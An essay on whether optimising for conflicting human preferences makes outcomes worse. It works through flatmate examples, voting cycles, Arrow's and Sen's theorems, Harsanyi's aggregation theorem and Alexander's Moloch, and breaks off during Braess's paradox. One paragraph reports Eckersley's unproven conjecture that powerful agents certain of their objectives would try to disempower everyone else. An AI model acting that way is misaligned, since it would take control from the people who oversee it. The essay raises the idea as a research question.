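# Does Optimising for Conflicting Human Preferences Necessarily Make Outcomes Worse?

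## What optimisation, conflicting preferences and worse outcomes mean

Two flatmates, Maya and Tom, share a thermostat. Maya is most comfortable at 18°C and Tom at 24°C, so no setting gives both of them what they want. This conflict is common enough that Sintov, White and Walpole (2019), in *Thermostat wars?*, used 1,568 diary records to classify how household members negotiate over temperature. The flatmates' disagreement raises, on a small scale, a question in ethics and the theory of choice: what happens to people when a person, an institution or a machine works hard to satisfy wishes that cannot all be satisfied?

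One pessimistic answer is that optimising for conflicting preferences necessarily makes outcomes worse. For example, Tom turns up the heating, Maya opens a window, the bill rises, and they resent each other more than they did when the flat was cold. Those who reject this claim think conflict only limits how much Maya and Tom can gain. They will never both have their ideal temperature, but both may still prefer a room at 21°C to an unheated one at 10°C.

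Few writers claim that optimising for conflicting preferences necessarily makes outcomes worse. David Manheim argues in *Values Weren't Complex Once* that people whose basic needs are met find ever more things to disagree about. In *The Cult of Optimization*, published in The Ideas Letter, Phil Tinline argues that employers who constantly score their staff make working lives worse, though he allows that optimisation under firm constraints could help save scarce resources. Whether either of them is right depends a good deal on what "optimisation", "conflicting preferences" and "worse outcomes" mean.

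### Three forms of optimisation

Osborne's *Mathematical methods for economic theory* gives the standard definition of an optimisation problem, with a set S of permitted options and an objective function f that assigns a number to each option. An option x* in S solves the problem if f(x) ≤ f(x*) for every x in S. The debate about human preferences needs a broader definition, in which optimisation is any process that searches possible states and moves towards those that score higher on some objective, whether a quantity or a ranking. Flatmates who adjust a thermostat half a degree at a time towards a better setting are optimising, even if they never reach the best one.

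Osborne's inequality implies that a solution scores at least as high on its own objective as every other permitted option, including leaving things alone. Someone who calls an optimised result worse must therefore be judging it by something other than that objective, or be thinking of several processes that work against one another.

In the simplest arrangement, one chooser optimises a combined objective. A landlord might add up how many degrees the flat is from each flatmate's ideal temperature and set the thermostat to minimise the total. The landlord has to combine two rankings into one, and there are proven limits on how well anyone can do that. In another arrangement, each person optimises for themselves, Tom with the radiator and Maya with the window, and the flat ends up at a temperature nobody chose. In a third, the process may optimise a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people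 want that leaves out some of what matters to them. A thermostat built to minimise how often anyone touches the dial could do so perfectly by locking it, even if both flatmates were cold. A failure of one arrangement is not evidence against the others, so Tom and Maya's conflict over the radiator and window doesn't show that a landlord would do badly.

### Preferences and the test for conflict

A preference is a person's ranking of one state of affairs above another, whether or not getting the preferred state would make them happier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective, comparative evaluations. Utility is a number that represents how strongly a person prefers a state. The word once meant pleasure, but Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and economists came to base utility on preferences instead.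 *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) notes that economists now generally define a person's utility as the satisfaction of that person's preferences.

A person's choices between gambles show how far apart their utilities are. If Maya is indifferent between a certain 21°C and a coin toss between 18°C and 24°C, then her utility for 21°C is halfway between her utilities for 18°C and 24°C. But Tom's utilities would describe his preferences equally well if they were all multiplied by ten. Adding his utility to Maya's, or saying that he minds the cold more than she minds the heat, therefore requires a further assumption about how strength of preference compares between people.

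The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a formal test, by which two rankings conflict if they place at least one pair of options in opposite orders. Maya and Tom conflict over 18°C and 24°C, but both prefer 18°C to 10°C. So people whose preferences conflict can still agree on how to rank many of the options, and in a cold flat Maya and Tom disagree only once the temperature passes 18°C.

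### Where conflicts come from

Some conflicts are rivalry over something scarce, such as the building's one parking space. Each flatmate wants it for their own use, and a second space would end the conflict. A commenter on Manheim's essay makes the same point about food, saying that societies have rules about who may eat what when food is scarce but not when it is plentiful.

The thermostat is different because Maya and Tom have opposite preferences about a temperature they share. More heating would not resolve the conflict. They could both be satisfied only if each bedroom had its own temperature control.

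A positional preference is a wish to rank above others, which one person can satisfy only if someone else ranks lower. *A Losing Game*, by the philosopher Drissen, distinguishes two meanings of the related term "positional good". The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term in 1976 for things in fixed supply, such as beachfront houses, that go to people with high relative incomes. Philosophers later used it for goods whose value to their owner depends on how much of the same good others have. A master's degree is positional in this later sense, since it gives a job applicant less of an advantage as more applicants hold one. Hirsch called the competition zero-sum, meaning that winners gain exactly what losers lose. Drissen argues that this is hardly ever true of the philosophers' version and prefers the term "win-lose", which means that one side can gain only if another loses, but the amounts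 may differ. The distinction matters here because a win-lose contest, unlike a zero-sum one, can change the total across all sides for better or worse.

People also have preferences about how others live. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, imagines a majority who want your walls white, or who insist that you sleep on your back. His best-known example is about who should read a racy novel. As the economics website Econlib describes it, Mr Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it to Mr Lewd. Mr Lewd would most like Prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it. They disagree about whether anyone should read the book, but both would rather Prude read it than Lewd.

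Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, separates personal preferences, which concern one's own experiences or situation, from political ones, which concern what others should get. The same demand can come from either. Chang repeats an example from Dworkin's earlier work, in which a white applicant favours a segregated law school. The applicant may want better odds in the competition for places, or may despise black people, which is a preference about other people's lives. Dworkin thought a defensible utilitarianism would ignore preferences of this second kind. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart replied that ignoring them undercounts the people who hold them.

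Finally, one person's preferences can conflict. Someone choosing a design for a building may rank the plans one way on cost and another way on beauty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another case, Warren Quinn's thought experiment of the self-torturer. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one, which earns him $10,000 and causes a barely noticeable increase in pain, but he may never turn it down. Every step looks worth taking, yet in the end he would gladly give back the whole fortune to be at 0 again.

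### Difference and the gains from a swap

Different tastes do not always conflict. If Maya likes fish and Tom likes lentils, each can cook their own supper. Different tastes can even be useful. Radford (1945) described a prisoner-of-war camp where everyone received a roughly equal share of essentials, and where trade let people act on their own tastes and made them more comfortable.

Suppose Maya and Tom each receive four bars of chocolate and four packets of tea. Maya gets 3 units of utility from each bar and 1 from each packet, while Tom gets the reverse. They swap one bar for one packet at a time, as long as both gain.

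| | Maya holds | Maya's utility | Tom holds | Tom's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 chocolate, 4 tea | 16 | 4 chocolate, 4 tea | 16 |
| After one swap | 5 chocolate, 3 tea | 18 | 3 chocolate, 5 tea | 18 |
| After four swaps | 8 chocolate, 0 tea | 24 | 0 chocolate, 8 tea | 24 |

In the swap, Maya and Tom have conflicting preferences as well as different tastes. The goods are scarce, and each would most like to have all sixteen items, which would be worth 32 to Maya. By the formal test, the two disagree on many pairs. Even so, every exchange leaves both better off. Each person's gain is measured on that person's own scale, so nobody has to compare Maya's units with Tom's.

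After the fourth exchange, no further trade can benefit both Maya and Tom. If Maya took back a packet of tea, she would gain 1 and Tom would lose 3. To compensate him, she would have to give him three bars, and would lose 9 by doing so. The allocation is Pareto-efficient, meaning that nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Harder bargaining from here can only shift goods from one to the other, but that doesn't mean the first four exchanges did any harm.

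### Three meanings of "worse"

The table measures preference satisfaction, which is one of several things people mean when they call an outcome worse. Dworkin divides theories of welfare along the same lines into three groups. In success theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person's preferences and goals are fulfilled. In conscious-state theories, it goes well to the extent that it contains enjoyment. The third group is objective theories, which *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) describes as lists of goods, such as health, education and friendship, that benefit people whatever they feel or want.

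For practical purposes, an outcome can be worse in three ways. People may get less of what they prefer. Their subjective outcomes may be worse, meaning that they feel or judge their lives to be going less well. Or their objective outcomes may be worse, meaning that their lives go less well on measures that do not depend on their own judgement, such as health, time or resources.

These don't always occur together, even in ordinary cases. Tom gets the 24°C he wants but sleeps badly. Someone who wants a forest they will never visit to survive may have that wish fulfilled without hearing of it, so nothing in their experience changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the old worry about people who are happy despite oppression or deprivation. They feel fine, but by other measures their lives are going badly.

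Chang draws on Sen to show another weakness of judging outcomes by preference satisfaction. Suppose that in two societies one person has gained utility and another has lost it, by the same amounts in both. In one society the government has taxed the rich to help the poor, and in the other it has let a sadist torture someone. A measure based only on utility would rate both changes the same. A process could therefore score well on preference satisfaction and still produce an outcome most people would call worse, because of which preferences it satisfied.

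### Worse than what, and for whom

"Worse" also needs a baseline to compare the outcome with. Suppose the flat is at 16°C at six in the evening and would fall to 10°C by midnight without heating, but a heater keeps it at 15°C. Both flatmates are one degree worse off than at the start, but five degrees better off than with no optimisation. If the heater's top setting would have kept the flat at 20°C, which is closer to each one's ideal, both are also worse off than in the best possible outcome. All three comparisons are correct, and an argument that switches between them can make the same evening look like a success or a failure.

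Each person's private ideal is a poor baseline for judging whether optimisation has made an outcome worse. Maya wanted 18°C and Tom wanted 24°C, so by that measure 21°C is bad for both of them. But no setting could give them both their ideal, and 21°C would fall just as short if it had been chosen some other way. The shortfall comes from the conflict between their preferences, not from optimisation.

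By the strictest standard, an outcome is worse only if it is Pareto-worse, meaning worse for at least one person and better for nobody. The flat is Pareto-worse at 15°C than at 16°C, but it is not Pareto-worse at 21°C than at 18°C, because Tom gains and Maya loses. When some people gain and others lose, we can compare outcomes by total discomfort or by how the worst-off person fares, and the answers differ. If a degree of discomfort counts the same for both flatmates, every setting from 18°C to 24°C is equally good by total discomfort, because their combined distance from their ideals is always six degrees. If we give priority to the worst-off flatmate, 21°C is best.

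In larger groups, an outcome can be better by one standard and much worse by the other. Chang cites Bernard Williams's case of a prejudiced majority who dislike the mere presence of a small minority. Removing the minority might raise the total, but it would be a disaster for the people removed.

### What "necessarily" demands

The claim that optimising for conflicting preferences *necessarily* makes outcomes worse means that it does so in every case. Even many examples of worse outcomes would not prove this claim, and one sound counterexample refutes it.

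The swap is such a counterexample. Maya's and Tom's preferences conflict, a process moves them step by step towards states that score higher, and both end up with more of what they prefer than they had at the start or would have had without trading. The table covers only preferences, but the subjective outcome also improves if Maya and Tom enjoy their rations more after the exchange, as Radford's prisoners apparently did. The objective outcome improves too if the chocolate and tea are replaced with two medicines that both can use but that each help one of them more than the other. The claim could still be defended by counting only conflicts with no room for agreement, but it would then be much narrower and would no longer cover a cold flat.

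Optimisation can do harm even when each step satisfies a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will always pay ten cents to exchange a stamp for one she prefers. She walks into a shop with A. The dealer trades her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She preferred each new stamp to the one she gave up, but she ends up with the stamp she came in with and thirty cents less.

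The claims worth testing lie between "always" and "never". One is that harm is typical, which requires evidence of how often it occurs in actual markets, institutions and machines. Another is that harm follows under stated conditions. The stamp collector loses money because her preferences are circular and she is willing to pay every time, however often she has already paid. If either condition is removed, the dealer's scheme stops working. Anyone who makes a conditional claim like this about a whole society has to show both that the harm follows from the conditions and that people or institutions meet them.

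## Combining conflicting preferences into a single objective

The simplest case against the pessimist has a single chooser, who adds up everyone's utilities and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose a landlord knows how strongly each tenant prefers each option in a set S. The landlord multiplies tenant i's utility, uᵢ(x), by a positive weight wᵢ, which fixes how much that tenant counts, and adds the results to get W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x). Let x* be an option with the highest W. However much the tenants disagree, x* is Pareto-efficient, and the proof takes three lines:

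1. If x* were not Pareto-efficient, S would contain an option y that gives every tenant at least as much utility as x* does and gives some tenant more.
2. Every weight is positive, so multiplying by the weights and adding up gives W(y) > W(x*).
3. But no option in S has a higher W than x*, so there is no such y.

The total also cannot fall below its value at the starting point s, because leaving things alone is one of the options, so W(x*) ≥ W(s). The total also stays at or above W(s) if a landlord never finds the best option but only makes changes that raise W, though stopping early may miss some gains.

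### Individual losses

A change can increase the total benefit while leaving some people with less than before. Suppose Maya and Tom have a spare room full of boxes, and their landlord is considering two other uses for it.

| Use of the spare room | Maya's utility | Tom's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the boxes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Drum studio for Maya | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Two desks and a screen | 6 | 6 | 12 |

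With equal weights, the landlord picks the drum studio, which raises the total from 10 to 13 but lowers Tom's score from 5 to 1. The studio is Pareto-efficient because both of the other uses would be worse for Maya, but the change still makes Tom worse off.

The landlord can avoid this problem by considering only options that leave nobody below their starting utility and picking the one with the highest total, which here is the desks. At least one option always qualifies, because the starting point does. The result is still Pareto-efficient, since any option that was better for one tenant and worse for neither would also qualify and would have a higher total. So a single chooser can optimise for conflicting preferences without making anyone worse off than they were at the start, by that person's own ranking.

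In this case, the rule leaves the total one unit lower than it could be. It also protects the starting point, even if that was unfair. If the room had begun as Maya's wine store, worth 7 to her and nothing to Tom, the rule would have blocked the desks because Maya would have lost just one unit.

### What the proof assumes

The landlord has to know the utilities. If Maya exaggerates her love of drumming, the total can rise on paper and fall in fact.

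The proof works for any positive weights, so the outcome is Pareto-efficient even if the landlord's way of comparing Maya's utility with Tom's is arbitrary. But the choice among efficient outcomes depends on that comparison. If we double all of Tom's numbers, which describes his preferences equally well, the studio goes from the best option to the worst, scoring 14 against 15 for the boxes and 18 for the desks.

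The proof also assumes a single chooser, since W doesn't determine the outcome if Maya and Tom each rearrange the room while the other is out. The objective must include everything the tenants care about, such as the noise. Their preferences must also be stable. If Tom starts to mind the drums only after a month of living beside them, the landlord's numbers will be out of date.

All of these can fail in practice. A more basic doubt is whether a group with conflicting preferences has a combined objective at all. People usually raise this doubt by considering votes instead of numerical preferences.

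### A majority vote that ends somewhere worse

Three residents of the building can afford one project. The options are a roof garden this year (x), the same garden next year (y), a new boiler (a) and a bicycle shed (b).

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | x | y | b | a |
| Voter 2 | a | x | y | b |
| Voter 3 | b | a | x | y |

The residents start with plan x. Someone proposes the boiler (a) instead, and voters 2 and 3 vote for it. Someone then proposes the shed (b), which voters 1 and 3 prefer to the boiler. Finally, someone proposes next year's garden (y), which voters 1 and 2 prefer to the shed. A majority supported every change, but all three residents prefer x to y, so the result is Pareto-worse than the plan they started with. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller, 2015) gives the same pattern with different labels.

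Suppose each resident gets 3 units of utility from their first choice, 2 from the second, 1 from the third and 0 from the last. Then x has a total of 6, a has 5, b has 4 and y has 3. At each vote two people gain one unit and the third loses three, so the total falls by one. A series of majority decisions can keep lowering total utility in this way because the result of each vote depends on how many people prefer each option, regardless of how much each person gains or loses.

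These votes also did not consistently raise any single objective. A score that matched them would have to be higher for a than for x, for b than for a, and for y than for b. It would also have to be higher for x than for y, because everyone prefers x to y. No set of numbers can meet all four conditions. People in this example do end up worse off by acting on conflicting preferences, but the process has no consistent objective, so the weighted-sum proof does not apply to it.

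The problem can also arise in larger groups. Felsenthal (2010), in *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, gives an example in which 11 voters choose among four candidates through a series of two-way votes, with the loser of each vote eliminated. Parliaments commonly use this procedure to choose between rival versions of a bill. After votes of 6 to 5, 6 to 5 and 8 to 3, the winner is a candidate whom all 11 voters rank below one of the losers. Felsenthal adds that this can happen under this procedure only if majority preferences form a cycle.

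### How far cycles reach

McKelvey (1979) proved the most sweeping result about such circles in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*. When policies vary in more than one respect, such as a tax rate and a level of spending, a chain of majority votes can generally lead from almost any policy to almost any other, including ones that are Pareto-worse than where the chain began. The proof assumes only that each voter's utility varies continuously with policy and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) point out in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that someone who controls the order of votes could therefore almost always get whatever result they wanted.

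McKelvey proved that such chains exist, not that voters follow them. If one chain leads from a good policy to a bad one, another generally leads back. For voters to end up with a bad policy, someone has to propose the right sequence, and the voters have to support each step without thinking about the next.

The three residents could avoid y by looking ahead if they knew the order of votes in advance: x against a, then the winner against b, then that winner against y. They would see that choosing the shed in the second vote means getting next year's garden in the third. Voters 2 and 3 both prefer the boiler to the garden, so they would keep the boiler, and it would win. No other project is better for all three residents. Osborne (2025), in *Sequential pairwise voting*, reports that when votes eliminate options one after another, voters who reason in this way never end up with an option when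 they all prefer another. They can under some other sequences, such as voting on separate issues in turn. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains* describes perfectly rational voters who know each other's preferences and still choose a package that is Pareto-worse than almost every alternative.

Cycles also depend on the kind of conflict. If the residents were voting on a temperature, and each preferred settings closer to their own ideal, the middle person's ideal would beat every other setting and there would be no cycle. Dividing a fixed sum, by contrast, does produce cycles. In Miller's example, three people share ten units, and a split of (3, 3, 4) loses to (4, 4, 2), which loses to (2, 5, 3), which loses to (3, 3, 4). The voting could go on forever, but since the total is always ten, nobody can gain without someone else losing, and no split is Pareto-worse than another. Any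 harm would have to come from the time and effort spent on voting.

It is hard to say how often this happens. If voters ranked three options at random, about 9% of large electorates would have no option that beats each of the others, and with 50 options about 85% would have none. Miller calls random ranking a worst case, because cycles become much rarer if rankings even slightly tend to follow a left–right scale. Researchers have found very few clear examples in real votes, though they seldom have the full rankings needed to spot one.

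Many people can be disappointed even when majority preferences don't form a cycle. In another of Miller's examples, five people vote on three yes-or-no issues, and three of the five lose on two issues each. The majority decisions still satisfy nine of the fifteen individual preferences. Reversing all three decisions would let those three people win on two issues each, but would satisfy only six preferences in total.

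### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that replacing majority voting with another rule for combining rankings cannot avoid the problem entirely. Suppose there are at least three options, and we want a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. The group should rank one option above another whenever everybody does. Its ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two, a condition known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. And no one person's ranking should determine the group's ranking regardless of everyone else's. Arrow showed that no rule meets all of these conditions.

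The residents' projects were scored with a voting method called the Borda count, which awards 3, 2, 1 and 0 points by rank. It produces a consistent group ranking of x, a, b, y, and it ranks x above y, as all three voters do. But it gives up one condition, independence. If the shed and next year's garden had never been proposed, the boiler would have beaten this year's garden by two votes to one. With them on the ballot, this year's garden beats the boiler, even though nobody has changed their mind about either project.

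This is awkward, and it gives people a reason to add hopeless proposals to the ballot. But it doesn't make anyone worse off than before. Arrow's theorem is about the lack of an ideal rule for ranking options, and it includes no starting point from which outcomes could get worse. A group can respect unanimous preferences if it drops independence.

A method for combining preferences can also collect more information than rankings. Of the 17 voting procedures in Felsenthal's review, the only two that satisfy independence ask voters to grade the candidates instead of ranking them. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley suggests that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, partly because the theorem assumes that nobody can compare the strength of different people's preferences.

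### Sen's liberal paradox

Sen's result concerns a racy novel and its two possible readers, Prude and Lewd. It looks more threatening because both would prefer the same alternative to the outcome they get.

Suppose two men, Prude and Lewd, may each decide whether to read a book. Prude decides between reading it himself and nobody reading it, and he prefers that nobody read it. Lewd decides between reading it himself and nobody reading it, and he prefers to read it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. So nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it, which ranks above Lewd reading it, which ranks above nobody reading it. Econlib's *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice* describes this circle. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* states the paradox as a clash between three demands on a rule for combining preferences: that it handle any preferences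 people may have, respect some personal freedom, and follow unanimous preferences.

If both men use their freedom, Lewd reads the book, which is Pareto-worse than Prude reading it but not Pareto-worse than nobody reading it, because Lewd gains. A chooser who maximised a weighted sum of their utilities would never give the book to Lewd. The loss comes from letting each man decide for himself, and most people would think that freedom worth the loss in this case. The two could also sign a contract under which Prude reads the book, but someone would have to check that he did. Or they could follow Dworkin and ignore preferences about other people's lives, in which case the paradox disappears, because Prude's wish to keep the book from Lewd no longer counts.

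### Harsanyi's reply

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), John Harsanyi defended the kind of sum the landlord uses. His aggregation theorem is the best-known argument that a group can have a consistent combined objective. It relies on people's preferences between gambles, which contain information that a simple ranking lacks.

Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* sets out the three conditions of Harsanyi's theorem for a fixed population. First, each person ranks gambles according to expected utility theory, as if they gave each outcome a utility and took the average weighted by probability. Second, the group's ranking of gambles also follows expected utility theory. Third, if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group, and it is better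 for the group if it is also better for anyone. Harsanyi proved that the group's ranking must then match a ranking by the sum of the individuals' utilities, given a suitable choice of scale for each person.

For example, Maya and Tom both want their building's one parking space. Having it is worth 10 to either of them, not having it is worth 0, and sharing it on alternate days is worth 4 to each. A coin toss for the space gives each an expected 5, so both prefer the toss to sharing, and the group must prefer it too. But by expected utility theory, the toss is only as good for the group as the average of its two results, so at least one of them, Maya having the space or Tom having it, must be better for the group than sharing. A group that prefers sharing to both results because it dislikes inequality therefore breaks one of the three conditions.

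Some critics reject one of these conditions. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a coin toss can be fairer than giving the space to Maya, even if it would be equally good for either of them to have it. A group that follows expected utility theory can't prefer the coin toss in that case. Others reject the third condition, since people may agree on a gamble only because they disagree about the odds. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argue that a group should defer to its members' tastes but not to their beliefs about facts. These are serious objections to the claim that a group *must* maximise a sum, but they do little to support the pessimist's claim that maximising one makes things worse.

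### Comparing one person with another

The theorem also leaves a gap that matters more for the landlord. Its utilities come from choices between gambles, and Sen and the economist John Weymark argued that such utilities may not measure well-being. Maya may refuse a bet simply because she dislikes risk. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no exact scale before decision theory supplied one, so Harsanyi had no established quantity to get wrong. Even if she is right, her argument concerns one person's scale and doesn't settle how to compare Maya's scale with Tom's. *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* notes that the original theorem allowed some people to count for more than others.

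*Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) starts with someone who has a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wonders which friend would enjoy it most. The giver has to compare how much each friend would gain, but not how happy they are to begin with. Maximising a sum of utilities requires the same kind of comparison. By contrast, John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst-off requires comparing how well off people are, but not how much they gain.

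The economist Lionel Robbins and others doubted that such comparisons mean anything, since nobody can look into another person's mind. Harsanyi answers that differences in taste have causes, such as genes, upbringing and experience. If we knew those causes and the psychological laws behind them, we could work out what a given situation would be worth to a given person. Our estimates are poor, especially for people from very different cultures, but a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. He admits that some cases may be hopeless. For example, he might never find out whether admirers of an obscure form of abstract art really enjoy it or are fooling themselves.

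This seems enough for ordinary decisions about heating or concert tickets. It is less reassuring when the stakes are high and the people are strangers, because an error in the weights then determines who gets hurt.

### Sacrificing the few

Even if we could compare people's utilities perfectly, maximising their sum can require terrible things. If a policy gives 999 people one unit of utility each and takes 900 from one other person, the total rises by 99, but that person's life may be ruined. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that our intuitions about equality mislead us here, because they come from sharing out goods rather than utility. This argument has some merit, since an extra £1,000 usually means more to a poor person than to a rich one, so maximising total utility already favours a fairly equal distribution of money. But the 900 in the example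 is already measured in utility, so the argument doesn't resolve the problem.

In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) still find Harsanyi's case for adding up well-being compelling. Those who don't can change the objective by giving priority to the worst-off or by using the rule against losses from the start. The objection gives them a good reason to be careful about what a powerful chooser maximises, but it does not make harm inevitable, because the harm depends on which objective people choose.

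### When principles conflict as well as people

Eckersley argues that for some decisions no single objective is acceptable. His main examples concern how many people should exist, which Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover because it assumes a fixed population. One example, due to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, starts with a small population of very happy people, A. Making them slightly happier and adding a great many people whose lives are barely worth living shouldn't make things worse. Population B is as large as this enlarged population, but everyone in it has the same very low but positive welfare. If we care enough about equality, B is at least as good as the unequal population. Population C is the same size as B and everyone in it is slightly better off, so C is better than B. Together, these three judgements imply that C is better than A. But C consists of a vast number of people with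 lives barely worth living, and most of us would say that A is at least as good. No complete and consistent ranking can fit all four judgements.

Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives, including AI systems and rigid bureaucracies, should not have an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes. One alternative is to leave some comparisons open. He proves that leaving only one open never resolves such a circle, because the other comparisons together imply an answer to the open one. Another alternative is to assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four links, so the probabilities of breaking each link add up to at least 1, and at least one link has a 25% or greater chance of being broken. For a circle with k links, that minimum is 1/k.

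The drawback is that a system that leaves some comparisons open may have no basis for choosing. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a human or choose at random, and admits that none of these is ideal. He also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives would almost always try to disempower everyone else. If true, this would be a strong reason to fear optimisation, but he offers no proof. He does prove that some sets of moral principles cannot all be satisfied at once. However, a decision that violates one of those principles may still leave everyone better off than before, particularly if it does not affect who will exist.

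### Goetz on averaging values

In an online essay, Phil Goetz argues against a different approach, responding to suggestions that a future AI should act on an average of humanity's values. He claims that each person's values have adapted to fit together and that averaging across people undoes this, so it would be better to choose one person's values.

Goetz represents a person's values by numbers for how strongly the person holds each one. Each pair of values has a weight from −1 to 1, which is positive if the two values tend to recommend the same behaviour and negative if they pull apart. Internal conflict is then

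IC = −Σ wᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs, vᵢ and vⱼ are the strengths of the two values, and wᵢⱼ is their weight. Lower scores mean less conflict.

Goetz's strengths run from 0 to 1, but this example extends them to −1, which means that an agent opposes a value. For two values with a weight of 1, an agent who holds both, (1, 1), scores −(1 × 1 × 1) = −1. An agent who opposes both, (−1, −1), also scores −(1 × −1 × −1) = −1. Their average, (0, 0), scores 0, so by this measure it is more conflicted than either agent.

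In the general argument, Goetz compares the average of a group's values with a patchwork person, who takes each value from a randomly chosen member of the group. He shows that the average has exactly as much internal conflict as these patchworks have on average. If real people's values fit together better than a random patchwork's, the average must have more internal conflict than a typical real person. He adds that the average would be unstable, because anyone who held those values could reduce the conflict by changing one or two of them.

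The algebra is sound, but it isn't clear why anyone should want a low score. One commenter on the essay prefers large loaves of bread to small ones and cheap loaves to expensive ones, but large loaves cost more. These values conflict in Goetz's terms, so the commenter asked whether he should start preferring small or expensive loaves. The sensible thing is to keep both preferences and buy the loaf with the best trade-off. Goetz replied that he had been thinking of cases like a soldier who tries to be a Christian and love his enemies, and conceded that this part of his model needed more justification.

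In the two-agent example, it is also odd to call an agent at (0, 0), which cares about neither value, more conflicted than one that cares intensely about both. The measure also ignores how each agent fares, even though choosing the first agent's values gives a perfect result by the first agent's standards and the worst possible one by the second's. Another commenter argued that a group's objective should represent its members, however hard that makes it to satisfy.

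Averaging can still produce very bad outcomes, for a reason unrelated to Goetz's score. Suppose Maya and Tom are sharing a car on a motorway. Maya wants to be in the left lane and Tom in the right, so the driver averages their preferences by straddling the line. Either lane would have been fine for both, but straddling the line may kill them. Averaging works for the thermostat because both flatmates can tolerate 21°C. In general, the midpoint is safe if each person's utility there is at least the average of their utilities at the two ends, which isn't the case for a position between two lanes.

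The landlord's method avoids the crash because it averages utilities rather than options. If each passenger gets 10 from their preferred lane, 6 from the other and 0 from the line between them, each lane totals 16 and the middle totals 0. The driver can toss a coin for the lane, or change lanes halfway. So anyone who combines people's wishes, whether by pooling their ratings to train a language model or by dividing resources between rival value systems, needs to check whether they are averaging utilities or options.

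## When each person optimises for themselves

People usually choose separately, as Tom and Maya do with the radiator and the window, instead of having a landlord decide for them. The proof for the landlord's case then no longer applies, so each person can do what is best for themselves and all of them can still end up worse off than when they started.

Scott Alexander makes this case in his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He takes the name of Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for the force behind outcomes that everyone hates and nobody chose. One of his fourteen examples, which the slide deck *Metaphysical Demons in Organizational Theory* reprints, is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. In clean water each farm would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so when they all pollute, none of them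 earns anything. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm runs a filter, each earns $700 a month.

A farmer who then switches off his filter saves $300 and loses $1, so his profit rises to $999, while everyone else's falls to $699. The other farmers have the same reason to switch theirs off. Once 400 have done so, the polluters earn $600 each, less than when everyone used a filter, but any one of them would still lose $299 by switching his filter back on. If all the farmers follow their own interest, their profits return to zero.

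Alexander's general argument has five premises:

1. People or organisations compete on some measure, such as profit, votes or number of offspring, and those who score too low lose their place.
2. A way appears to score higher by giving up something that all the competitors value.
3. Someone takes it, and the others must follow or lose their place.
4. Once everyone has followed, they rank about where they did before, so they have gained nothing to make up for what they gave up.
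5. The competitors cannot make and enforce an agreement to stop.

So they all end up worse off. Alexander adds that the process repeats until there is nothing left to give up. He imagines rats on an island with so much food that they have time to make art. They multiply until food runs short. The rats who give up art to look for food then leave more surviving young than the others, and after some generations none of the rats make art.

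### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest version of this trap. Each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither betrayed the other. Maya and Tom are in the same position if they play music in neighbouring rooms and each can turn it up to drown out the other. Maya's utility comes first in each pair.

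| | Tom plays quietly | Tom plays loudly |
|---|---|---|
| Maya plays quietly | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Maya plays loudly | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Tom plays quietly, Maya gets 4 by playing loudly and 3 by playing quietly. If Tom plays loudly, she gets 1 by playing loudly and 0 by playing quietly. She does better by playing loudly in both cases, and so does Tom. They therefore both play loudly and get 1 each, which is Pareto-worse than the 3 each they would get if both played quietly.

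### Braess's paradox

More options can also make everyone worse off. The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed this for road traffic in 1968. *Braess's Paradox* (Rathour, 2021) reproduces the road map for a standard version, in which 4,000 drivers want to get from Start to End. One route goes through A and the other through B. Each has a narrow stretch, which takes x/100 minutes when x cars use it, and a wide stretch, which takes 45 minutes regardless of traffic.

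| Stretch | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Start to A | x/100 |
| A to End | 45 |
| Start to B | 45 |
| B to End | x/100 |

If 2,000 drivers take each route, every journey takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes. A driver who changed routes would make the other narrow stretch slightly busier and arrive slightly later. This split is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

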